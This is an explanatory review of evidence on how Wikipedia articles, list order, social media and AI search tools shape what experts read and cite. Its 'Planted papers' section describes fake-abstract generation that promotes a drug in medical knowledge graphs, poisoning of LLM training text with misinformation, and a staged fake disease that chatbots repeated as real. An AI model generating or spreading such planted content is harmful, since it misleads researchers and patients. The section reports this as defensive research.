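Randomised trials have a comparison group, which the tobacco campaign and Operation Shocker lacked. Experimenters pick some items at random, make them easier for experts to come across, and then compare what the experts write about those items with what they write about the rest. Several teams have done this with chemists, surgeons, life scientists and Irish judges. Economists and physicists have been the subjects of natural experiments, in which chance rather than a researcher decided which papers came first in a list.

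Giving an item more exposure can lead experts to read it more, cite it more, or reach a different conclusion because of it. Only a changed conclusion or a changed choice of project would be useful to the firm that wants Brandt to drop her drug. The trials give good evidence about reading and mixed evidence about citation, but none measured whether an expert reached a different conclusion.

### Chemistry articles on Wikipedia

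*Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (Thompson and Hanley, 2017) tested whether an encyclopedia article changes what chemists write. Thompson and Hanley paid doctoral students $100 an article to cover topics that Wikipedia lacked. Most were graduate-level, such as the synthesis of hydrastine, because Wikipedia already had 93% of the advanced undergraduate topics they checked. The students wrote 43 articles. In January 2015 Thompson and Hanley uploaded a random half and held back the rest. Volunteer editors accepted some of the uploaded articles, sent others back as too technical and merged others into existing pages. The uploaded articles averaged more than 4,400 views a month.

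Citations of Wikipedia would have been a poor measure of its influence, since only about 0.01% of scientific papers cite it directly. Thompson and Hanley looked for its wording instead:

1. They counted how often each word appeared in a Wikipedia article and in a scientific paper, ignoring the order of the words. Each text became a long list of numbers, or vector.
2. They gave rare words more weight, so that "hydrastine" counted for far more than "the".
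3. They calculated the cosine similarity of the two vectors, (a · b) / (|a| |b|). This is 0% if the texts share no words and 100% if they use the same words in the same proportions.
4. They did this for papers in 50 leading chemistry journals, taking those published in the six months before the upload and those published between three and nine months after it.
5. They compared the change in similarity for the uploaded articles with the change for the withheld ones.

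The average similarity was about 11%. Chemists' vocabulary shifts all the time, and over this period it moved 0.08 percentage points away from the withheld articles and 0.04 points towards the uploaded ones. The difference, 0.12 points, is the estimated effect of being on Wikipedia. Using simulations, Thompson and Hanley translate this into about one in every 830 meaningful words, or fewer than five words in a typical chemistry paper of 3,900 words.

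That is an average over thousands of papers, most of which had little to do with the topic. The shift was larger in more closely related papers, rising from 0.08 points at the 25th percentile of similarity to 0.18 at the 75th. It was largest in papers from the richest countries. This may be because chemists there have access to the journals and can follow up a Wikipedia article more easily, or because the topics came from courses at universities such as Harvard and Cambridge and suited them better.

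Thompson and Hanley also checked whether the scientific papers cited in the students' articles gained citations. Papers cited in the uploaded articles received about 21% more citations than those cited in the withheld articles, but the standard error was larger than the estimate. Some other analyses of the same 107 papers gave statistically significant results. Thompson and Hanley call this causal evidence in their abstract, but their more cautious description in the main text, "suggestive, but not conclusive", is better.

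Thompson and Hanley extrapolate roughly to all academic publishers and estimate that each $100 article changed about 400,000 words across some 85,000 papers. They use this to argue for public funding of Wikipedia, since it is about 2,000 times cheaper per word than spreading ideas through ordinary research grants. Writing Wikipedia articles would also be a cheap way for a company to promote a product, although changing about five scattered words per paper may not achieve what the company wants.

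### What 43 articles can support

The lottery involved only 43 articles, although the analysis uses 887,159 pairs of Wikipedia articles and scientific papers. If one topic came into fashion in 2015, thousands of pairs would shift together. Thompson and Hanley's margins of error allow for this, but the standard method of doing so tends to understate uncertainty when there are few independent groups.

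The withheld topics also had an average of 1,934 papers each in Web of Science, a citation database, compared with 858 for the uploaded topics. With so few topics, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. Comparing changes rather than levels corrects for much of this imbalance, but perhaps not all of it, because the vocabulary of a busy topic may also change faster. This matters because about two-thirds of the estimated effect comes from the falling similarity of the withheld articles.

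In November 2015 Thompson and Hanley ran a second trial with 45 articles on econometrics, the statistical branch of economics, but these drew only about 100 views a month each. The estimated effect was 0.07 points, with a margin of error that included both zero and the chemistry result, so the second trial neither confirms nor contradicts the first. The chemistry trial is reasonable evidence that a widely read summary slightly changes how scientists write, but the estimate of one word in 830 could easily be off by half in either direction.

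### Case summaries for Irish judges

Judges in Ireland, as in Britain and the United States, must follow the earlier decisions of higher courts, and they cite those decisions to justify their own. *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning* (Thompson, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Wikipedia affects which decisions Irish judges cite. Fewer than ten Irish cases had Wikipedia articles when the trial began. Staff and students at Maynooth University's law school summarised 154 Supreme Court decisions, which were matched in pairs by area of law, year and citation record. The team uploaded one randomly chosen summary from each pair to Wikipedia and withheld the other. Most of the uploaded summaries went online in May 2020 and the data end that December, so the team followed most cases for only about seven months.

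In the year before the trial, judges cited the average case 0.52 times a month. Putting a summary on Wikipedia added 0.12 citations a month, a rise of 23%. MIT News reported this increase as statistically significant, but the published paper gives a 7% to 12% probability of such a result arising by chance, depending on the method.

The result for the High Court is much firmer. Its citations of the summarised cases rose by 66%, and the probability of a rise this large by chance was less than 1 in 1,000. The result held when Thompson and colleagues left out each pair of cases in turn. They found no detectable effect in the Court of Appeal or the Supreme Court. The High Court must hear witnesses and establish the facts before it applies the law, and it had one judicial assistant for every 76 judgments, compared with one for every 26 in the higher courts. Thompson and colleagues therefore suspect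 that people short of time turn to the quickest summary. This explanation is plausible, although the courts differ in other ways too, and it would also apply to many scientists.

The wording of judgments also moved towards the uploaded summaries. *Trial by Internet* (Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues, 2022), an account of the same experiment, reports that judges came to discuss the cases in ways comparable to the students' framing. The statistical evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the effect on the High Court's citations.

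Thompson and colleagues also found that High Court citations supporting the judge's own argument rose by 85%, while citations of cases the judge was distinguishing from the one at hand barely changed. They take this as a sign that judges or their assistants were using Wikipedia themselves. If only the lawyers had used it, lawyers on both sides would have brought summarised cases into court, and both kinds of citation should have risen.

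This argument is weaker than it looks. Before the trial, the average case had collected 3.0 supportive citations and 0.42 negative ones. Even if Wikipedia raised both by the same percentage, there would be about seven new supportive citations for each new negative one, and a trial of this size could easily miss the increase in negative citations. More than four-fifths of the additional citations were neutral, meaning that the judge mentioned the case as background. The trial therefore shows that High Court judgments cited the summarised cases more often, but not who found the cases on Wikipedia or whether they were looking for support.

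### The order of a list

The Wikipedia trials gave experts something new to find. Someone who controls a feed can also influence what people read just by changing the order, as Brandt's literature service did when it put the failed trials first. Every Monday, the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American organisation that circulates new economics papers, sends more than 23,000 subscribers a very similar email, which lists about 20 papers on average.

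Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2015), in *It's Good to be First*, studied what happened to the papers at the top of the list. The order depended on when staff finished checking each paper, which authors could not predict, although nobody had designed this as a trial. They found no sign that the papers in first place had more eminent authors than the rest.

Physicists have a similar list. Each weekday arXiv, an online archive where they post papers before publication, announces new papers roughly in the order they arrived after a 4 p.m. deadline. Many authors have noticed, and submit just after the deadline to be listed near the top. In astrophysics, five times as many papers arrived in the ten minutes after the deadline as in an ordinary ten minutes. Those papers later had a median of 20 citations, against 9 for papers whose authors had not hurried, mostly because authors hurry to submit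 their best work.

To separate this self-promotion from the effect of position, Haque and Ginsparg (2009) picked out papers that reached the top by accident, having arrived well after the deadline on days when few other authors had submitted sooner. The table compares these papers with papers lower down the same kind of list.

| List | Extra downloads for first place | Extra citations for first place |
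|---|---|---|
| NBER email, economics | 29% | 27% |
| arXiv, astrophysics | 53% | 44% |
| arXiv, high-energy physics (theory) | 44% | 38% |
| arXiv, high-energy physics (phenomenology) | 46% | 71% |

The NBER figures are averages and the arXiv figures are medians, so they are not exactly comparable. The citation estimates are also less certain than they look. The margin of error for the NBER runs from almost nothing to more than 50%. In physics, the percentages amount to three to five extra citations over several years, and the accidental cases may include a few authors who aimed for the top but submitted late. But four lists in two disciplines all show the same effect. Expertise offered little protection, since subscribers with university email addresses favoured the first paper almost as strongly as everyone else.

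Being at the bottom of a list can also help a paper. The last paper in the NBER email got more views and downloads, but showed no clear increase in citations. *Last but not Least* (Haque and Ginsparg, 2010) found that in two branches of high-energy physics, papers near the end of a list gained almost as many readers and citations as papers at the start.

Surprisingly, a paper's position on a single day still shows in its citations years later. Haque and Ginsparg suggest that a few extra readers produce a few early citations, which lead other researchers to the paper. They also suggest that some papers may be more or less interchangeable, and that authors may cite whichever one their community has settled on. If so, first place might change which paper gets the credit without changing what anyone believes.

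The effect on any one reader is small. The average NBER paper received 921 views, so being listed first adds about 300 views, from roughly one subscriber in 75. That might be enough for a curator who wanted to influence a whole field, since the advantage recurs every week without extra effort and accumulates. A firm that wanted to influence Brandt in particular could not count on her being among the readers affected.

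After Feenberg and colleagues reported their findings, the NBER began to randomise the order of its email. They had suggested this remedy in an article for the economics website VoxEU, along with a second one, which was to build the bias into ranking algorithms "to achieve policymaker objectives". The second remedy would be steering, although they proposed it openly and for public purposes. Haque and Ginsparg thought random order might do readers a disservice, because self-promoted papers are better on average. They leaned towards giving each reader a personalised list, which would remove one bias but give whoever designs the personalisation more control.

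### Tweeting papers

Extra readers do not always produce extra citations. Haque and Ginsparg describe a trial by Phil Davis and colleagues (2008), in which eleven journals made randomly chosen articles free to read. People downloaded the free articles more often, but researchers were no more likely to cite them a year later. Many of the extra readers may have been students, patients or others who don't write papers. An older natural experiment suggests that extra readers can increase citations. Research covered by a newspaper usually gained citations, but when a strike stopped the newspaper's distribution, the studies it would have featured did not get the same increase.

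Trials of promotion on Twitter, now X, have given conflicting results. In *Does Tweeting Improve Citations?*, Luc, Archer and colleagues (2021) tweeted a random half of 112 papers on heart and chest surgery through a network of surgeons with about 53,000 followers in total. A year later, the tweeted papers had gained an average of 3.1 citations each, and the others 0.7.

Branch, Côté and colleagues (2024) ran a larger and longer trial, reported in *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*. The researchers, life scientists with big Twitter followings, tweeted 10 randomly chosen papers from each of 11 journals and compared each paper with four others from the same journal and month. Immediately after the tweets, people downloaded the tweeted papers about three times as often as the others. After three years the tweeted papers had 7% more citations by one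 count and 12% more by another, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The difference in timing could explain part of the conflict. Most papers have hardly any citations after one year, so a tweet that led a few surgeons to cite a paper sooner would look like a large gain, even if the other papers caught up later. The audiences also differed. Surgeons tweeting to surgeons may reach a higher proportion of people who will write on the same subject.

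But the surgeons' result is implausibly large. It implies that tweeting multiplied citations by more than four, whereas first place in the NBER email, which reaches thousands of professional economists, raised them by about a quarter. With only 56 papers in each group, a few highly cited ones could also strongly affect the average. Davis's 2020 reanalysis of the trial found no citation benefit. The life scientists' trial is the better guide. It can't rule out a gain of about 10%, but it would almost certainly have detected a fourfold increase.

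### Whether anyone changed their mind

Of these trials, Thompson and Hanley's came closest to measuring a change in research, because they analysed the chemistry papers section by section. Wikipedia shifted the wording of introductions, results and conclusions by about 0.1 points each, but they found no clear effect on abstracts or methods sections. Methods sections describe the experiments that chemists chose to do, so this might suggest that Wikipedia changed how chemists described their work but not what they worked on.

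Thompson and Hanley warn against reading it that way. They looked only at papers published within nine months of the upload, and most chemists would have planned their experiments before the upload. The estimate for methods sections was also too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one on introductions. The shift in the conclusions sections doesn't mean that chemists concluded anything different, since an author can pick up a phrase from Wikipedia without changing their view of the chemistry.

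The Irish trial measured what judges cited and how they wrote, but not who won. MIT News illustrates the finding with an imaginary judge who has provisionally decided for the defendant, looks up some helpful precedents on Wikipedia and paraphrases the summaries in her judgment. In this example, Wikipedia changes the reasons she gives but not the outcome. The reasons still matter because later courts rely on them, and Brian Flanagan, one of the researchers, warned that "adversarial actors" might exploit this. To find out whether Wikipedia changes verdicts, the researchers would have to check whether litigants win more often when the precedents on their side have summaries. They would need the lawyers' written arguments, which were not readily available.

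More basically, these studies reveal little about conclusions because they compared items rather than readers. Comparing papers can show that the one at the top of a list attracts more attention. To learn whether a list changes minds, a researcher would have to give different lists to different people, then ask what they believe or see what they study next. The NBER may already have part of the data. If its randomised emails give different subscribers different orders, its records could show which papers each economist saw first, and a researcher could compare that with what each economist went on to write.

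## AI literature search and what researchers cite

The NBER's email and arXiv's daily list show every subscriber much the same papers. Search engines rank papers separately for each query, and a growing number of researchers use AI assistants that read and summarize the results for them. Most of the evidence on these tools comes from working researchers, but it covers what they open and cite, not what they come to believe. Nearly all of it concerns influence that is a side effect of the tools rather than a deliberate attempt to steer researchers.

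### How researchers find papers

In December 2025 the publisher Springer Nature released a survey of how researchers look for content. *Researchers’ Use of AI for Content Discovery and Submission Decisions* (2025) reports that 65% used specialist search engines such as Google Scholar, 46% publishers' platforms, 41% library databases, 41% general search engines, 36% colleagues' recommendations, 23% AI tools such as ChatGPT and 20% social media. The sample was 3,825 researchers, according to Kharkiv Polytechnic Institute library's *Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Researchers from Springer Nature*.

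Including the 9% who named something else, the shares add up to 281%, so the average respondent used nearly three ways of finding papers. This limits what anyone could achieve by controlling one of them. But they aren't fully independent, because a colleague who recommends a paper may have found it on Google Scholar.

Other publishers asked broader questions in 2025 and got higher figures. Elsevier reports in *How AI is transforming researchers’ daily work* that 58% of researchers had used AI tools for work, up from 37% a year earlier, and that 61% use AI to find and summarise new studies. Since 61% is more than 58%, it is presumably a share of the AI users, which would be about 35% of all researchers. Wiley found that 84% used AI for something and 62% for research and publication tasks, according to Research Information's *Researchers’ AI expectations undergo “significant reality check”*.

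Google Scholar sorts its results by "relevance" unless the user changes the setting. According to *Will a Facebook-style news feed aid discovery or destroy serendipity?* (Matthews, 2021), Google says the ranking considers a paper's full text, where it appeared, who wrote it, and how often and how recently other papers have cited it. Outsiders do not know how much each factor counts. Michael Gusenbauer and Neal Haddaway, specialists in literature searching, tested 28 academic search systems and judged half of them unsuitable for systematic reviews, which are meant to find all the research on a question. They found that Google Scholar returned different results for the same query at different times. Google replied that users who make the same query at roughly the same time see the same articles. If Gusenbauer and Haddaway are right, Brandt could not tell from a change in her results whether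 someone had altered the ranking.

Publishing the code does not fully solve the problem. Semantic Scholar, a search engine run by the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, uses a neural network to measure how similar papers are. The algorithm is open to inspection, but it compares papers along hundreds of dimensions. Dan Weld, who helped to build the system, told Matthews that English has no good words for these dimensions, so any explanation of a recommendation is bound to be incomplete.

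AI assistants, such as Perplexity or the "deep research" features of chatbots, select results from an ordinary search index and summarize them. If the index has a slanted ranking, the assistant starts from slanted material and then makes its own selection. If the successful trials of Brandt's drug were on page three of a ranked list, she could still find them there. An assistant might leave them out of its summary without telling her how many papers it had omitted, and that number matters a great deal, as it did with her five genuine studies.

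Researchers may not think to ask for it. *AI, libraries, and literacy*, a 2026 editorial in a medical librarians' journal, warns that because AI tools are usually right, even people who know the tools make mistakes can get used to trusting them.

Some large publishers own both search tools and the journals those tools recommend, which gives them a motive to tilt the results. One neuroscientist told Matthews that publishers would favour their own content if it were profitable. Matthews found no evidence in 2021 that they did. Elsevier said that the recommender in Mendeley, its reference manager, did not take account of a paper's publisher.

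### Popularity that feeds on itself

A ranking can favour some papers heavily without anyone intending it. The essay *Recommender systems, stigmergy, and the tyranny of popularity* (Dunivin and Smaldino, 2025) compares scholarly search to an ant trail. Each ant follows the strongest scent and adds to it, until the whole colony walks one narrow path. Biologists call this kind of indirect coordination stigmergy. In science, citations act as the scent. A search engine puts highly cited papers first, researchers find and cite them, and the new citations reinforce their ranking.

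Suppose two equally good papers answer the same question about nerve pain. Paper A has 11 citations and paper B has 10, and every year 100 new papers cite one or the other. Their citation counts after five years depend on how much ranking first increases a paper's chance of being cited.

| Ranking | Citations of A | Citations of B |
|---|---|---|
| Random order for each search | 261 | 260 |
| Most cited first, and first place brings 27% more citations | 291 | 230 |
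| Most cited first, and first place brings 90% of the citations | 461 | 60 |

The 27% is the estimated advantage of first place in the NBER email. At that rate the feedback is fairly mild, since paper A's lead can never exceed 27%. It becomes severe only if researchers rarely look past the top result, or if paper B has slipped to a page that few people open. In that case a one-citation difference at the start decides which paper becomes known in the field. A curator would need to intervene only briefly, because two early citations for B would put it first and the ranking would keep it there.

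Dunivin and Smaldino do not measure how strong the feedback is in any real search engine. They accept that some concentration is useful because it gives researchers a common set of references, but they think the present degree crowds out unusual ideas and less prominent scientists. Polonioli had raised the same worry in *The ethics of scientific recommender systems* (2021), along with the risk that recommenders would keep scholars away from opposing views. Matthews describes research from 2016 that found older articles were receiving a growing share of citations and suggested Google Scholar's first page as a possible cause. But the data scientist Mike Thelwall told him that scientists were citing famous papers because of their fame long before search engines existed. Web of Science, which Dunivin and Smaldino discuss alongside Google Scholar, by contrast put the newest papers first by default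 when Matthews was writing.

Their main proposal is to let researchers set the weights themselves. Suppose that an engine scores papers from 0 to 1 for relevance and for popularity. Paper X gets 0.9 for relevance and 0.1 for popularity, while paper Y gets 0.6 and 0.9. With equal weights, the totals are

X: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50

Y: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75

and Y comes first. A researcher who wants less famous work could raise the weight on relevance to 0.8 and lower the weight on popularity to 0.2. X would then score 0.74 and Y 0.66, so X would come first.

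This would weaken the feedback but would be a poor defence against steering, because users can adjust only the factors the platform discloses. If the platform secretly added 0.1 to Y's score, Y would return to first place with 0.76. The researcher might trust the result more than before because she had just chosen the weights herself.

Dunivin and Smaldino also suggest adding some randomness to the scores and using language models to interpret researchers' requests. A researcher could ask in ordinary words for recent or little-cited papers, and the model would adjust the search and return direct links. In their example, an assistant finds some studies of craft guilds among the results and offers to shift the search towards them. This is helpful, but it means the assistant is influencing the research question as well as the reading list.

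### Wider reading and narrower science

The largest study of what AI search does to scientists' reading found no sign that it sends them back to the same famous papers. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, used records of 246 million views and downloads on arXiv, which show who opened each paper and which site had sent them. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, the first widely adopted AI search tool, which ran on the language model GPT-4. The team compared people who reached arXiv from Bing with people who reached it from Google, before and after the release:

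effect = (change among Bing users) − (change among Google users).

This subtraction removes any trend that affected both groups equally, such as a general move towards newer papers. After the release, Bing users opened books at a 26.3% higher rate. They also opened less-cited works, and the median age of the works they opened fell by 0.18 years, or about two months. Kusumegi and colleagues think Bing users opened more books because language models can find relevant passages deep inside long texts.

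Because researchers don't cite every paper they open, Kusumegi and colleagues also studied reference lists. They trained a detector to recognise abstracts written with the help of a language model and ran it on 2.1 million preprints from arXiv, the biology archive bioRxiv and the social science archive SSRN. They counted authors as adopters from their first flagged preprint, and compared changes in adopters' reference lists with changes in non-adopters'. Adopters became 11.9% more likely to cite books. The median age of their references fell by about four and a half months, and the citation impact of the works they cited fell by about 2%. In SSRN, the results for books and for citation impact were not statistically significant.

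Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim to have shown causation. The Bing comparison doesn't separate people who used the chat from people who used ordinary Bing search. The analysis of references has a bigger weakness, because the detector identifies help with writing, and an author can find every reference by hand and then polish the abstract with ChatGPT. Adopters also increased their output by 36% to 60%, depending on the archive, and authors who write more may move to newer subjects, where the literature is more recent. The effects are small, and the data end in mid-2024, before assistants could carry out long searches on their own. Still, both analyses found effects in the same direction, and neither supports the fear that AI would simply lead researchers to cite the classics even more.

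Hao, Xu and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*. They used a language model to search 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025, and identified about 311,000 (0.75%) that had used AI methods. On average, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received almost five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

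To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. A language model converted each paper's title and abstract into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together.
2. The team drew random batches of AI papers and of other papers from each field, and calculated the centre of each batch.
3. They measured the distance from the centre to the farthest paper in the batch.
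4. They repeated this for 1,000 samples in each field and compared the medians.

The median distance was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. In their abstract, Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics studied by this amount. But the figure compares two groups of papers and does not measure a decline over time. Fewer than 1% of papers used AI, so its use could hardly have narrowed science as a whole by nearly 5%. The distance also depends on one outlying paper, which makes it a fragile measure. Still, other results support the finding. AI papers were less evenly spread across topics, and the contraction appeared in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

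Papers citing the same earlier work cited one another 22% less often when that work had used AI than when it had not. Hao and colleagues call this pattern "lonely crowds", in which many researchers work on the same popular problem without building on each other's work. They found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data, which may explain much of the narrowing. They too say that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

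The two studies mostly concern different tools. Many of the AI papers used older methods of data analysis, such as support vector machines, which sort data into categories. The political scientist Henry Farrell points out in *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* (Programmable Mutter) that the research was not aimed at detecting language model use. A geologist who classifies satellite images with a neural network might still find all her reading through colleagues.

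But both findings could hold even for a single search tool. Suppose ten pharmacologists each read eight papers that none of the others read, 80 in total. They then start using the same assistant, and each now reads ten papers, four that none of the others read and six recent, little-cited ones that the assistant recommends to everybody. Each reads more papers than before, and newer and less-cited ones, but together they now cover only 46. Kusumegi and colleagues' measures would show an improvement, because the age and citation count of references don't measure how much different people's reading overlaps.

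Neither study shows whether anyone steered the researchers, because neither team recorded which conclusions the papers supported. Kusumegi and colleagues measured how old and how famous the papers were, and Hao and colleagues measured how far apart their topics lay. If the assistant's six recommendations were all failed trials of Brandt's drug, the pharmacologists' reading would still look healthier than before, as long as the trials were recent and little cited. To detect such steering, a researcher would have to compare the results of the recommended trials with those of all the trials the assistant could have recommended.

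### Citation bias in AI recommendations

Kusumegi and colleagues were responding to a worry that language models would recommend famous papers too often because those papers are overrepresented in the text the models learned from. *We need to rein in AI's gatekeeping of science*, a 2025 preprint, says AI recommendations already do this systematically, at the expense of innovative work.

*Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* (2026) compared what several tools returned on a handful of clinical topics in cardiology. The articles that ChatGPT-5 found had a median of 130 citations, the highest of any tool, which fits the worry that AI search favours papers that are already highly cited. But experts judged 90% of its articles relevant, also the highest share, compared with 20% for Scite, a tool that analyses how papers cite each other. In a field where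 large trials settle many questions, the most cited papers are often the ones a doctor needs. The experts may also have been more likely to judge a paper relevant if they already knew it.

This result is compatible with the Bing study. The cardiology researchers compared the output of different tools, whereas Kusumegi and colleagues compared what people opened before and after the arrival of one tool, which used a much older model. ChatGPT-5 could recommend more famous papers than its rivals and still lead some users to work they would otherwise have missed. The evidence for a general bias towards famous papers is mixed.

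The differences between tools are clearer. PubMed, the standard medical database, returned the highest proportion of review articles, at 38%, while the AI tools returned nearly twice as many original studies as PubMed. A cardiologist who switched tools would see a noticeably different literature. Because tools differ this much even without deliberate slant, a moderately slanted one would be hard to detect.

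### Planted papers

An outsider who cannot change a ranking may be able to change the material it ranks. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, by Yang, Xu and colleagues, studies this threat to medical knowledge graphs, which are databases of links, such as "this drug treats this disease", that software extracts from millions of papers. Researchers use these graphs to rank drugs that might be worth testing.

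Yang and colleagues built a graph from 3.8 million papers and developed Scorpius, a system that generates fake abstracts to promote a chosen drug. They found that a single fake abstract moved the drug from the top 1,000 candidates for a disease into the top ten in 71.3% of cases. Human evaluators could not easily tell the fakes from abstracts written by people.

Yang and colleagues also tested defences. The fakes had less effect on graphs built from peer-reviewed articles than on graphs built from preprints, and less effect on larger graphs with more kinds of information. A strict filter for suspicious links greatly reduced the effect, but it also deleted many genuine links and made the graph less useful. They hope to improve the filter and to take account of when each paper appeared.

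This was a simulation, and no scientist chose a project because of the altered rankings. Drug companies use knowledge graphs, but they also test candidates in the laboratory, where a worthless drug should eventually fail. By then, a research team would have wasted time and money on the false lead, which is what the Americans behind Operation Shocker had hoped Soviet chemists would do. An attacker who plants false papers also risks having them found and withdrawn. The owner of a search tool could avoid that risk by steering Brandt with genuine papers.

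Chatbots may be open to similar tampering. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning* (2025) reports a simulation in which researchers planted medical misinformation in a popular collection of training text.

At least one documented case occurred outside a simulation, though researchers staged it as a test. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and her team invented bixonimania, an eyelid condition supposedly linked to computer screens. They posted two blog posts and two preprints about it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. By April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were describing the condition as real, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms matched it. Some of these answers were replies to general questions about discoloured eyelids that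 did not mention bixonimania.

According to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, the preprints also misled three researchers in India, who cited them as genuine in the peer-reviewed journal Cureus. The journal retracted their paper after the hoax came to light. The researchers can hardly have read the preprints closely, since one preprint stated that the entire paper was made up and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise. *AI, libraries, and literacy* says published research commonly cites nonexistent papers invented by AI tools.

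The bixonimania case shows that a planted paper can reach both chatbots and the scientific literature, but Osmanovic Thunström's team had no product to sell or rival to damage. Neither Smithsonian magazine nor Yang and colleagues describe a company or government doing the same thing for gain. An invented disease is also an unusually easy subject, because no genuine research exists to contradict the fakes. A fake trial of Brandt's drug would have to compete with dozens of real trials that a chatbot could draw on.

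## Systems that suggest research questions

Search tools influence what scientists study only indirectly, through what they read. Some newer systems suggest research questions, or forecast which discoveries are coming and who will make them. Of all the tools scientists use, these come closest to directing discoveries, because whoever controls the suggestions could steer scientists' work without changing what they believe. The evidence comes from publication records, tests of language models and ratings by small groups of researchers. Most of it concerns what the systems suggest, with very little on what scientists did next.

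### Predicting discoveries and discoverers

In the 1980s the information scientist Don Swanson combined findings from two separate medical literatures. Some researchers had linked Raynaud's disorder, in which the fingers lose circulation, to thick blood, and others had found that fish oil makes blood less thick. Fish oil might therefore help, but only a scientist who knew both literatures would have thought of it. Later experiments supported the idea.

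Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, built a forecasting method on the same insight. They define a discovery as the first published report that a known material has a certain property, such as a drug's ability to treat a disease. Such a discovery should come sooner if the people who study the property already know the material, or know someone who does. The method works like this:

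1. Each paper becomes a link that joins its authors to the materials and properties named in its title or abstract. An ordinary graph has links between pairs of things. This one is a *hypergraph*, because a link can join any number of them.
2. A program takes a random walk through the hypergraph. It starts at a property, picks a random paper that mentions it, and picks a random author or material from that paper. It then moves to another paper with the same author or material, and so on.
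3. The program repeats this many times, deletes the authors from the recorded walks, and treats each walk as a sentence. An algorithm designed for language then gives every material and property a position in space, placing those that often occur near each other in the walks close together.
4. The program ranks the materials by how close they are to the property and predicts that the top 50 will turn out to have it.

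Authors matter because the walk can move through them from one subject to another. If a chemist who studies a particular property once wrote a paper with an expert on sodium nitrite, the walk can pass through them to sodium nitrite, much as the idea might come up in conversation.

Sourati and Evans tested the method by giving it only papers published before a cutoff date and checking its predictions against what scientists reported afterwards. The cutoff was the start of 2001 for energy materials and existing drugs, and the start of 2020 for Covid-19. They compared the results with those of models that used only the content of the research.

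| Task | Result, compared with content alone |
|---|---|
| Materials with useful electrical properties | About 100% more correct predictions |
| Existing drugs for 100 diseases | 43% more |
| Covid-19 drugs and vaccines, after 12 months | 38% correct, against 10% |
| Covid-19 drugs and vaccines, by July 2021 | 42% correct, against 12% |

Sourati and Evans describe the Covid-19 result as an improvement of up to 400%, but 38% is 3.8 times 10%, which is an improvement of 280%. Not all of the gain comes from using information about the scientists. For energy materials, a version without that information still did much better than the older method, perhaps because vague words in the abstracts had made the older method less accurate.

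A Covid-19 prediction counted as correct if the treatment reached a registered clinical trial, whether or not it worked, so the method was forecasting what doctors would decide to test. It picked out progesterone, for example, because its walks linked coronavirus research to research on the female reproductive system. Two teams did begin trials of progesterone, partly because fewer women than men were dying of the disease.

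It could also forecast who would make a discovery. Of the 50 scientists it ranked highest, 40% reported a new thermoelectric or ferroelectric material within a year, and 20% a new photovoltaic one. Some of them may have been prolific authors who would have reported something in any year. Sourati and Evans suggest that a service could use such forecasts to recommend members for a research team. They also warn that people could use the system as a "scoop-machine" to take discoveries that others were about to make.

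The firm that wants Brandt to drop her drug could also use the forecasts to find the few pharmacologists closest to an important result about the drug and offer them something else to work on. But these forecasts are less reliable in medicine than in materials science. According to the published version of *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, the overlap between the experts on a drug and the experts on a disease predicted how soon a discovery came for 67 of the 100 diseases. The average correlation for those 67 was weak, at −0.18.

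### Ideas that scientists would miss

The same hypergraph can help find ideas that scientists are unlikely to reach. Sourati and Evans score each candidate on its scientific plausibility, judged from published text, and on its distance from the researchers who study the property. A setting called β determines how the two scores combine. When β is 0, only plausibility counts. Negative values favour ideas close to what researchers already know, and positive values favour distant ones, which Sourati and Evans call "alien".

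As β rose, scientists published fewer of the suggested discoveries and usually took longer to reach those they did publish. In the Covid-19 test, nobody had reached any of the suggestions made with β above 0.4 by the end of the study. The best values of β were usually between 0.2 and 0.3, where the ideas were unlikely to come from scientists but still looked promising, in many cases more so than the discoveries scientists had published.

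"Promising" here means that an idea scored well in a theoretical calculation, such as a physical simulation of a material or a map of how proteins interact. Nobody had tested most of these ideas in a laboratory. Axios' *AI is speeding up scientific discoveries and helping to spot new ideas* reports that Evans was working with several laboratories in 2023 to build such tests. It also quotes Iyad Rahwan of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, who doubted that people would act on machine suggestions they found unintuitive. If he is right, it would be easier to steer a scientist towards a question close to her own work than towards an unfamiliar one.

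### When a forecast makes itself true

In *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, the philosopher Donal Khosrowi argues that developers are wrong to present such systems as mere predictors. If the systems work as intended, scientists will act on their suggestions, so the systems will steer research as well as forecast it. Social scientists call a forecast *performative* if it affects the outcome it describes. For example, an economist's prediction that a bank will run short of money may lead customers to withdraw their savings and cause the shortage. A forecast can also defeat itself, as when a scientist avoids a question because a tool predicts that her rivals will pursue it.

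Suppose a tool gives Brandt a ranked list of ten questions about nerve pain. She studies the first and publishes a discovery two years later. The tool's developers add this to their record of successful predictions. Khosrowi has four concerns about such systems, each giving a different reason to doubt that her success supports the ranking.

The first is performativity. In a hypothetical example, a hundred laboratories each have their own list of ten questions and time to study one. The question ranked first leads to a discovery 30% of the time and any of the others 50% of the time, so following the ranking is worse than choosing at random. In one case, the laboratories never see the ranking and all choose at random. In the other, sixty study the question ranked first and forty choose at random.

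| | Discoveries from first-place questions | Discoveries from tenth-place questions | All discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No laboratory sees the ranking | 3 | 5 | 48 |
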